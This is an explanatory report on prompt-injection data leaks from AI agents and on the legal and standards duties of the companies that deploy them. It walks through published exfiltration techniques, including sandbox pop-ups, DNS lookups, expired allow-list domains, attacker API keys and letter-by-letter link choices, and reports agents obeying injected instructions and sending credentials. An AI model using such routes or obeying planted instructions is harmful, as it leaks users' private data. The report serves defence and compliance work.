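Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. At the June release, personal accounts could still use data that OpenAI had already copied from a connected service, because searching that copy sends no live request, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026).

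In a managed workplace, much of the protection depends on the administrator. OpenAI advises against connecting untrusted apps and against letting ChatGPT write anywhere an attacker might see the result. It considers it less risky to let ChatGPT read through a trusted app, although the app can still supply the data an attacker wants. The company could connect its mail and contracts for reading only. If it also let the assistant post in a channel that suppliers can read, it would reopen a way for data to leak, even with Lockdown Mode on.

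Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model. A hostile instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer, so the manager could get a summary with false bank details. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, and mentions enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques as remaining risks.

In February, OpenAI recommended the setting for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and wrote that most people didn't need it. Its later description is broader, covering people and organisations that handle sensitive data, which would probably include a purchasing department. Willison welcomed the setting because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could deceive. He also inferred that ChatGPT's defaults can't robustly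 protect against a determined attacker. That seems right, since the setting would otherwise have little purpose.

### The exits that OpenAI missed

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode within months. ChatGPT can preview web pages it writes. OpenAI runs the preview in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited rights, and asks the user before the preview contacts anything outside. But TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that the sandbox's permissions let a page open pop-up windows, which ran outside the sandbox. OpenAI had blocked the obvious way to open one. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* describes how Check Point's Alexey Bukhteyev opened the window from a second frame inside the page, where the block had no effect.

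In the demonstration, the victim only had to chat with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. In the older desktop app, the window opened without a click, and the victim's messages went to the attacker's server. OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September 2026, and Check Point confirmed that the technique no longer worked. The research doesn't document any mass theft of real conversations, according to InfoCom's Greek press report *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026).

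Blocking outward communication would have worked if OpenAI had blocked all of it, but that required its engineers to identify every part of the application that could send a request, including a preview window.

Check Point has found other overlooked ways for data to leave ChatGPT. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one in the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. It used domain lookups, the queries a computer sends to find the server for a domain name. An attacker who runs the lookup service for a domain can receive data hidden in the names being looked up. OpenAI fixed this on 20 February, a week after it announced Lockdown Mode, according to TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era*.

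In another case, different accounts' code environments couldn't contact each other, but all of them could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* reports that they could also edit descriptive fields on that server, so one account's environment could leave a message there for another's. Once a victim's session had taken in the attacker's prompt, Check Point could use those fields to send the session commands and get back data from the victim's Gmail. OpenAI has since retired the server.

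### Allow-lists in Salesforce and Claude Cowork

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Noma Security injected instructions through the public enquiry form that made the agent put potential customers' email addresses into the URL of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from a list of domains it assumed it still controlled, but one had expired. Noma registered that domain and received the data in its server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agents from generating links to untrusted domains.

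A routine check of who owned each domain would have caught this lapse in upkeep. Google chose worse entries for its coding tool Antigravity. Willison notes that the default list for the tool's browser included a service that lets anyone set up an address and see the requests sent to it.

The leak in Claude Cowork is harder to blame on poor upkeep of the allow-list, because the permitted domain belonged to Anthropic and the product couldn't work without it. The files went to the attacker's account because the injected instructions supplied that account's API key, and the software that enforced the list checked only the destination. Permission to contact the domain allowed the use of every function it offered, for any account, but Anthropic had assumed it was permission to deal with one trusted party. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* now recommends treating each entry on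 an allow-list as a "capability grant".

Anthropic repaired the leak with a program inside Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which Claude's code runs. The program intercepts requests to Anthropic and passes on only those that carry the session's own token. Anthropic's servers couldn't do this check because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs. The repair resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, with the token as the capability. It still relies on a fixed limit, but adds the token check because filtering by domain alone didn't prevent the leak.

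A fixed limit makes a known fault easier to repair, but only once someone treats it as a fault. Anthropic could have made the repair earlier. Johann Rehberger had found the same fault in Claude's chat application in October 2025, and *Claude Pirate*, a post on his site Embrace The Red, suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that it should have accepted it. Cowork came out in January 2026 with the fault still unrepaired, and PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak two days later.

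Anthropic reports that in its incidents the standard isolation software held up, but a filter it had written itself failed. Engineers have tested that isolation software against skilled attackers for years. The faults in ChatGPT and Agentforce were also in how OpenAI and Salesforce had configured their own products. A company that writes its own rules for the mailbox assistant should expect most of its mistakes to be in those rules.

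### Leaks through a choice of links

Claude's web-fetch tool had a stricter rule than an allow-list, because Claude could not open an address it had composed itself. An injected instruction to add the user's data to an address would therefore fail. In documentation from September 2025, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had come from earlier searches and fetches, and warned that some risk remained.

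Ayush Paul's attack used the links inside fetched pages. His site gave Claude a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each led to a page with further links, so Claude could spell out the user's name by choosing which to follow. The rule was based on the assumption that an address could carry private data only if the model had composed it. Paul had written every address in advance, but Claude's choice among them still carried data, as in the example of the 1,000 product pages. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

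Radware's second attack on ChatGPT got around OpenAI's similar rule in the same way, using a set of fixed addresses to leak data one character at a time, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The principle behind the rule was at fault, because restricting who wrote an address can't control what the choice of addresses reveals. After Anthropic's fix, an attacker would have much more trouble arranging that choice, but some choice remains because Claude can still open addresses from its search results.

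An application's developer can also weaken the rule by accident. Many applications paste outside text into the user's message before sending it to the model. If the mailbox assistant did this with emails, every link in a stranger's email would count as one the manager had supplied.

### Messages to the user in Copilot Cowork

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork would ask permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that messages to the user's own account were exempt and that users had no setting to change this. Such a message can still reveal data to someone else if opening it loads an outside image whose address contains download links for the user's files.

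The attack worked in all five trials with Claude Opus 4.7, according to daily.dev's summary, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Administrators could limit the damage by restricting downloads from SharePoint, but that also interfered with legitimate work. When Willison wrote about the leak in May 2026, he mentioned no fix by Microsoft. Blocking outside images in the agent's messages would be a direct fix and would inconvenience users very little. The approval rule failed because of an exception to it, so this was also a gap in coverage.

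A five-out-of-five result is typical when a fixed limit fails. An attack that works against a trained model may still fail on some attempts, but a gap in a fixed limit is open every time, for every customer with the same settings, until someone closes it. This consistency also means that a retest can confirm the repair, as Check Point's did for the pop-up windows.

Fixed limits can also stop attacks that a model cannot be trained to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee asking them to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs. The prompt came in as a user request, so the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded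 that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the model's reach.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Some actions are right only in certain situations, so a fixed rule can't decide whether to allow them. Meta's Rule of Two and CaMeL both leave some of these decisions to a person. Until recently, Claude Code also asked its user by default before running most commands.

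Anthropic published a test of human approval in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

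| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

*Calculated from the counts that Anthropic published.*

Auto mode missed 116 clearly dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having the testers review every command that auto mode allowed would therefore have lowered the share of clearly dangerous commands missed from 11.0% to 10.4%.

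The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on a live system, since neither the code nor the computer was theirs. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The low stakes probably mattered more, so 13.6% may well be too low for people protecting their own work. But the true figure would have to be several times higher for human review to come close to the classifier.

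The study also doesn't report how often each reviewer refused harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. But the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test, so excessive refusals are unlikely to explain its lead.

A more serious limitation is that the study didn't test prompt injection. The swapped command was plainly dangerous, whereas a good injection leads to an action that looks like part of the job. Both reviewers would probably do worse on such actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many got through because they were file edits, which the classifier doesn't review.

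Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, was defending a decision it had already made, and used the same announcement to promote auto mode as a way to get more work done. It also seems to define the product's responsibility narrowly. After Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code, starting from a request to summarise a web page, Anthropic told him the behaviour was as designed, The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports. Still, Anthropic published its counts and enough of the design for others to repeat the study. Willison, who doubts Anthropic's larger claims about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly.

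Anthropic's usage data fit the study. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though this is weak evidence on its own because most of the requests are harmless. Many users have also set Claude Code to skip some or all of these requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

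Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

### When asking a person still helps

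Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. In the study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers who reached 50 requests and those who didn't.

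Fatigue can't be the main problem, though, because even the fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Asking less often would help, but people also need to understand each request and have a reason to read it.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a job, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan is a readable description of the whole job, and users see far fewer plans than action requests. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans and are willing to refuse them. It isn't a measure of safety, since people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it's dangerous.

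For the mailbox assistant, approval is most likely to work for rare, hard-to-undo actions that the manager can judge from what she knows about her job, such as sending a price schedule to a new address. The request should show the full address, the attached document and a note that the company has never written to this address before. Ordinary code should fill in those details from the message itself, because a deceived model might describe the recipient as the supplier's new account manager. The system must also wait for her answer before sending anything, which Notion's agent failed to do in the hiring-tracker leak.

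Most users of Anthropic's Cowork are not programmers, and a request to approve a shell command would be useless to them. Anthropic considered this when it designed Cowork, and decided that administrators should set an absolute boundary when approving an exception takes expertise the typical user lacks. At launch, Anthropic also told users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which both Willison and PromptArmor thought was unfair to ordinary people.

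Fixed limits can make approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could do more without being able to cause much harm. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each action about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often when it goes off track. Interrupting may stop an agent that is gradually damaging code, but a leak that takes one web request is over before anyone can step in.

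Anthropic itself still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What the limits cost a lawyer and a public chatbot

Whether to accept these restrictions depends on what a leak would cost. If C is the yearly cost of the lost functions, L the loss from a leak, and p₀ and p₁ the yearly chances of a leak without and with the restrictions, then the restrictions are worth having when:

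(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose a lawyer uses an assistant to compare a client's confidential files with untrusted documents from the other side. In Lockdown Mode, she could still upload and analyse both. She would lose deep research and live browsing, and a stored copy of a legal database might lack last week's judgment. If these limits added 20 minutes to her work on each of 225 working days, she would lose 75 hours a year, or £15,000 at £200 an hour. If a leaked merger file would cost the firm £2 million, the restrictions would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of a leak by 0.75 percentage points.

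Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but a reduction of that size is easy to believe for a lawyer with valuable files and determined opponents. She can also give up less by doing her legal research in a separate chat without client files. This is convenient because users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. She should also turn off ChatGPT's memory, which Lockdown Mode doesn't change. The personal details that Ayush Paul extracted from Claude came from its memories of past conversations.

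Human approval also suits her work if the assistant asks only before a document leaves the firm. She knows who should receive it, and a mistake could breach her duty to the client.

By contrast, if a town council's chatbot answers questions about opening hours and rubbish collection, reads only public pages and has no access to residents' records, a leak would reveal almost nothing, so L is close to zero. Confining it to stored pages would add little protection and could make it give last month's opening hours. Its main risk is a false answer, which limits on outgoing requests don't address. The council would do better to restrict the chatbot to pages that only council staff can edit.

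Human approval wouldn't help the council much either. The person using the chatbot is a stranger and may be the attacker, and paying an employee to check every answer would defeat the purpose of having a chatbot. Residents will sometimes type in private matters, such as a debt or an illness, so the conversation can contain sensitive data. Blocking outside images in the chatbot's answers would close one common way for that data to leak, and the chatbot can answer routine questions, such as when the library closes, without them.

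## What law and security standards require, and who answers for a leak

A company that connects an assistant to its mail and files may have to justify that decision to a regulator, a court or the people whose data leaked. The security duties in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover any unauthorised disclosure of personal data, whatever technique the attacker used. They therefore apply to prompt injection, even though the European Union (2016) adopted the regulation six years before anyone reported the attack.

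### The duties in the GDPR

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The company using the mailbox assistant is the controller, and a vendor that hosts the assistant is usually a processor.

Article 5(1)(f), as worded in Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, sets the general principle that the controller must ensure "appropriate security", including protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss. Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to show that it has done so. A company that protected its assistant well but kept no record of why it chose those protections could therefore struggle to defend itself.

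Article 32 makes the principle more specific and applies to processors as well. The UK's version, *Article 32 Security of processing*, requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". An organisation choosing measures has to consider the state of the art, the cost, the purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. The article's examples include encryption and regular testing of safeguards. Regular testing is much more relevant to prompt injection than encryption, which does little because the assistant has to read the decrypted mail and can then leak it as plain text.

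Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller to build data protection into a system's design and, by default, to process only the data each purpose needs. This gives legal force to the access limits that regulators recommend for agents. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, particularly if it uses new technology. An assessment would probably be needed for an assistant that reads clients' correspondence alongside strangers' email, but probably not for one that answers press enquiries. If the assessment finds that the risk would still be high after all safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

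A company can infringe several of these articles through one leak, and the maximum fines differ. Infringing Article 25, 32, 33 or 35 can cost up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For infringing the principles in Article 5, the limits are €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €300 million would face a maximum of €10 million under Article 32 and €20 million under Article 5, since the percentages give smaller amounts. Actual fines depend on factors such as negligence, the kind of data, the safeguards in place, and whether the company itself reported the leak.

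### What "appropriate" can mean when no complete fix exists

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in case C-340/21 that a court can't infer from a leak alone that security measures were inappropriate. The case arose after criminals attacked a Bulgarian public agency and people's data appeared on the internet. A court has to examine the measures themselves, and the controller, here the agency, has to prove that they were appropriate. According to a summary by ICLR, which publishes law reports, the court reasoned that it would make no sense to let controllers defend their measures if the law obliged them to prevent every breach.

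A company can therefore use a language model lawfully even though nobody can rule out prompt injection. But it can't defend itself just by showing that an outsider's prompt injection caused the leak. Researchers have warned about the attack since 2022, so a company would struggle to call it unforeseeable. It would have to explain why it gave the assistant access to that data and the means to send it out.

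The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on Article 25 tie "state of the art" to technology available on the market, which limits what a regulator can expect. On that reading, a company should consider measures it can buy or switch on today, such as a read-only mail connection, a more resistant model or a mode that blocks live web requests. A regulator would find it harder to insist on a research design such as CaMeL.

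Companies should also weigh the cost of a security measure against the risks and the nature of the data, according to Recital 83 of the GDPR, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Disconnecting client records from the morning summary might take an administrator an afternoon, and the summary would lose nothing, so a company that left them connected would have almost no defence. Turning off web access would make the purchasing staff's work much harder. A company might reasonably keep it if the assistant could reach only business phone numbers, but not if it could reach medical files.

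A company can cite measured attack rates and approval prompts in its defence if they fit its own system. A vendor's score from fixed attacks on one model would carry little weight if a fallback model had answered the hostile email. A company that relied mainly on employees to approve each action would have to address Anthropic's finding that most testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

Article 32 leads to much the same conclusion as David C's advice on systems that can't tolerate the residual risk. If no other available measure makes the risk to clients acceptable, the appropriate one is to keep their records away from the assistant.

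This standard is vague, so a company may learn what was appropriate only after a leak. Cases about ordinary hacking give some guidance. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a supplier to the UK's National Health Service, £3.07 million. Attackers had got in through an account without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The failure was easy to judge because the remedy was cheap, familiar and effective. No single defence against prompt injection is all three yet. Narrow permissions come closest, since the ICO, the AEPD, the NCSC and OWASP all recommend them.

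### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the attack. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their ...". A stranger who plants instructions in an email is making such an attempt. The article also lists specific threats, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model produce errors, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the attack fits the general wording and arguably the second of these threats.

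Like Article 32 of the GDPR, Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no fixed pass mark. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the requirement is partly one of proportionality, because technical solutions have to suit the risks and circumstances. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and, under Article 13, the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. A buyer could therefore ask what attacks the provider tried, but neither Article 13 nor Article 15 specifies how many may succeed.

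These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

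The mailbox assistant probably isn't high-risk, because summarising suppliers' mail is not one of the listed uses. A system that scores job applicants would normally be high-risk. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV so that the model recommends an interview. Article 15 covers that manipulation even if no data leak, because the article protects the system's outputs as well as its confidentiality.

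A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. This matters because vendors replace models every few months.

### The US rule for health records

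If the assistant worked for an American clinic and its mailbox held patients' records, the HIPAA Security Rule would apply. This rule binds most US healthcare providers, health insurers, and the contractors that handle electronic health information for them. They have to analyse the risks to that information, reduce them to a reasonable and appropriate level, and protect the information against reasonably anticipated threats. They also need a way to record and examine activity in their systems.

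Prompt injection has been at the top of OWASP's list for several years, so it would be hard to describe as an unanticipated threat. The clinic should include it in its written risk analysis, along with the mailbox, the records the assistant can open and every way the assistant can send data out. Like the GDPR, the rule lets an organisation consider its size and the cost of measures, so a small practice and a national hospital chain could reasonably choose different measures.

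HIPAA also requires the clinic to presume that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. That period starts when the clinic would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, so neglecting its logs does not extend the deadline.

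### What ETSI asks for

Technical standards give more detail on how to build and test a system. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published TS 104 223 in April 2025. Its successor, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), is a European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

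Companies are free not to follow the standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The catalogue of EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation linked to it, so following the standard does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. According to Wired-Gov, the UK government will update its own code of practice on AI security to match the standard.

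The standard assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts the model or system, and a system operator deploys it. One company can have both roles. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of the requirements would have a direct effect on the mailbox assistant:

- Its permissions on other systems shall be no wider than its functions need, and the developer and operator shall assess the risk of each.
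- Both shall keep an inventory of their assets and of the connections between them.
- The operator shall test the system before deployment and log what the system and its users do.
- If human oversight is one of the safeguards, they shall verify and maintain the technical measures that make it work.

Under another requirement, a developer that identifies a threat it can't resolve must tell the operator, and the operator must tell the users. The operator would therefore have to tell the purchasing manager that an email can deceive her assistant. The standard also accepts that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after an organisation has applied its controls.

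ETSI lets operators choose controls according to cost and "corporate risk tolerance". The test in Article 32 of the GDPR is different because it concerns the risk to other people, such as a client whose payment history could leak, rather than the company's willingness to risk its own money.

The standard also has gaps on prompt injection. Its introduction names indirect prompt injection as a distinctive danger of AI, but none of its 13 principles mentions the attack. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning and two attacks on the privacy of training data as examples. Under another, developers should check that outputs don't give operators or users unintended influence over the system, but this leaves out an outside attacker who sends an email. The general duty to withstand adversarial attacks covers that attacker, but it doesn't specify how strong an attacker the system should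 withstand.

The standard recommends independent testing and sharing the results with operators, but requires neither. A vendor could therefore claim conformity after testing its own product and keeping the findings private. A customer that wants to see the results should require this in the contract. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess a system against the standard.

### OWASP's lists and NIST's work on agents

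OWASP publishes a list for agents alongside its list for language models. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, other entries cover poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent.

The list for agents also introduces the principle of least agency, which the security company Aikido summarises as granting only the autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than limiting access. The mailbox assistant might need permission to read a contract and to write to suppliers, but have no good reason to send a contract without asking.

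These rankings help a company decide what to look for, but they can't be used to pass or fail a product. In September 2026, OWASP announced the donation of a more practical document, the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits while an agent is running. Steve Wilson, who founded the list for language models, said security should assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity drew a similar lesson from the 2026 list, where he thinks expert opinion and recorded incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells protection for agents, but David C, who has nothing to sell, gives advice consistent with Bargury's lesson.

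CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that on 12 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked industry, academics and security specialists how to develop and deploy agents securely. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative also covers ways for agents from different vendors to work together and methods for testing their resilience and security. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative may lead to guidance that influences procurement, checks on vendors and the supervision of regulated industries. NIST's guidance often becomes binding because buyers write it into contracts.

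| Text | Legal force | What someone could test or check |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5(1)(f), 25 and 32 | Binding where personal data are involved | Whether the company limited access, tested its safeguards and recorded its reasons |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Binding if the risk to people is likely to be high | Whether the assessment came before deployment and covered injection |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Binding after a reportable breach | The time between awareness and notification |
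| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider's tests and the level of security it declared |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding on most US healthcare organisations and their contractors | The written risk analysis and the activity logs |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Permissions, inventory, logs and tests before deployment |
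| OWASP's lists | Voluntary | Whether the company considered each risk |
| NIST's January 2026 request | A request for views, with no duties | Nothing |

### The leak of client records as a legal case

Suppose the company's sales department also uses the assistant and has connected it to client records. A hostile email makes the assistant send the names, home addresses and payment histories of 300 clients to a stranger's server in a series of web requests.

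Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide to the notification rules, gives the legal definition of a personal data breach, which is a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The assistant's permission to open the records and fetch web pages is weak grounds for arguing that no safeguard failed, because nobody had authorised the stranger to receive the records and the company's security didn't stop the disclosure. The company should treat the leak as a breach even if it can't tell whether the stranger read the server's log.

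The earlier theft of contract prices would not normally trigger the GDPR's notification duties, because a price agreed between two companies is not usually personal data. The loss of names and signatures from the same contract might trigger them. A confidentiality clause could also require the company to warn the supplier.

As controller of the client records, the company is responsible for notifying the supervisory authority of a breach. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the controller to do this without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A notification made after 72 hours must include reasons for the delay. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay, but Article 33 sets no deadline in hours for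 this.

Suppose the vendor discovers the leak on Friday afternoon and tells the company at 10:00 on Monday. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, the company normally becomes aware of a leak when the vendor informs it, so its 72 hours end at 10:00 on Thursday. The vendor may have to explain why it waited until Monday. A contract can prevent a dispute over the delay by requiring the vendor to report within a set time, such as 24 hours.

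If the risk to people is high, the company also has to inform them. Criminals could use home addresses and payment histories to impersonate the company and demand money, so the company should probably contact all 300 clients. It needs to know whose records were leaked to do this, and a log of only destinations and sizes wouldn't show that.

A company may also never become aware of a leak like EchoLeak. The 72 hours don't start until the controller knows about the leak, but a company that couldn't detect it might have infringed Article 32 by failing to monitor the assistant.

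The notification rules may soon loosen. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed a 96-hour deadline and a duty to notify the authority only when the risk is high. The company would then have until Friday at 10:00, and a leak of business email addresses alone would probably need no notification. But this is only the Council's negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't begin until its members agree on their own position.

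### How responsibility divides

Clients can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if an infringement harmed them. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can itself count as harm, so a client may be able to claim before any fraud occurs. The company is liable unless it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event. Blaming the attacker would not be enough if the company had left records connected unnecessarily.

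The vendor's liability is narrower. A processor has to pay only if it failed in duties that the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. Article 32 is one of those duties, so a vendor that left a known flaw in its image filter could be liable. It is less clear whether the vendor acted outside the company's instructions. A client could argue that it did, because the company never told the assistant to send records to a stranger. The vendor could reply that it supplied the tool as agreed and that the company chose what to connect. A contract that lists the permitted recipients and actions would strengthen the client's argument.

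The model developer's responsibility depends on where the data go. If the vendor sends each email to the developer's servers, the developer is usually a further processor with security duties of its own. If the company runs an open model on its own computers, the developer never handles the records and is unlikely to be liable under Article 82 of the GDPR. Article 15 of the AI Act adds no security duty here, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the mailbox assistant isn't one.

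When several organisations are responsible, each is liable to the clients for the whole amount. Suppose a court awards €300 to each of the 300 clients, or €90,000 in total, and finds the vendor two-thirds responsible. The clients can collect the full €90,000 from the company, which can then claim €60,000 back from the vendor. A liability cap in the vendor's contract might reduce what the company recovers, but it wouldn't bind the clients, who never agreed to it.

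It would be fair to divide responsibility for a leak according to who could have prevented it. The customer decides which records to connect and whether the task needs them. The vendor designs the link filters and the sandbox, and chooses the fallback model. The model's developer has the most influence over how often the model follows instructions injected by an outsider. In EchoLeak, customers had no setting that would have prevented the attack, so most of the responsibility would have belonged to Microsoft. The customer bears more responsibility if its administrator carelessly adds an entry to an allow-list.

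Vendors affect how responsibility is divided through what they classify as a vulnerability. For example, Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a flaw to fix, while Anthropic said Claude Code behaved as designed in Rehberger's attack. A vendor that accepts a report as a vulnerability normally owes its customers a fix, but if it calls the problem a known limitation, customers have to manage it themselves.

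Neither label settles the legal question. A clear warning makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance, and the company should mention the warning in its impact assessment. But a general statement that injection is possible would be a poor defence for a vendor that knew of a specific leak and did not fix it. The GDPR already requires a contract between controller and processor that covers instructions, security and help with breaches. The company could add terms that count a successful prompt injection as a "security incident" and require the vendor to give notice before it changes the main or fallback model.

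### A sample requirement

The law and the standards leave the company to decide what its tests should cover. For the morning summary, it could put the following requirement in its contract with the vendor. The wording and numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any regulator or standards body.

1. Before release, and after every change of model, tool or permission, an independent tester attacks the assistant through email text, attachments, calendar invitations, stored contract drafts, saved notes and supplier websites.
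2. The tester knows how the assistant works and uses 300 different scenarios. Each scenario allows 200 attempts, and the tester may revise the attack after every failure.
3. The tester repeats all the scenarios with every model that can answer a request, including each fallback model.
4. The assistant can open only messages that have arrived since the last summary. It fails if it opens a single contract, client record or older message.
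5. The assistant fails if any data reach a server that the tester controls, or an account that the tester holds with a permitted service. This covers web requests, searches, images, links, messages, shared files and domain lookups.
6. The vendor reports every scenario in which a model obeyed an injected instruction, even if another safeguard prevented the leak.
7. A named director with the power to switch off the assistant reviews the results and accepts the residual risk in writing, for at most 12 months.

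Points 4 and 5 require zero failures because ordinary code can enforce them. The requirement does not set a zero-failure limit for the model's own mistakes, because a strong attacker with 200 attempts broke most current models in nearly every coding scenario. Reporting those mistakes still helps the director see how much depends on the other safeguards.

The test uses 300 scenarios so that a perfect result would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of similar scenarios are vulnerable to an attacker of the same strength. The calculation is the same as for Anthropic's browser test.

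With one main model and one fallback, the full test could take 120,000 attempts. A small company couldn't run that by hand, but a vendor could automate it and share the results with all its customers. Each customer would still need a smaller test of its own permissions and allow-list, where many mistakes are likely. An assistant could also pass all seven points and still give the manager a criminal's bank details, so the company would need a separate test for false answers.

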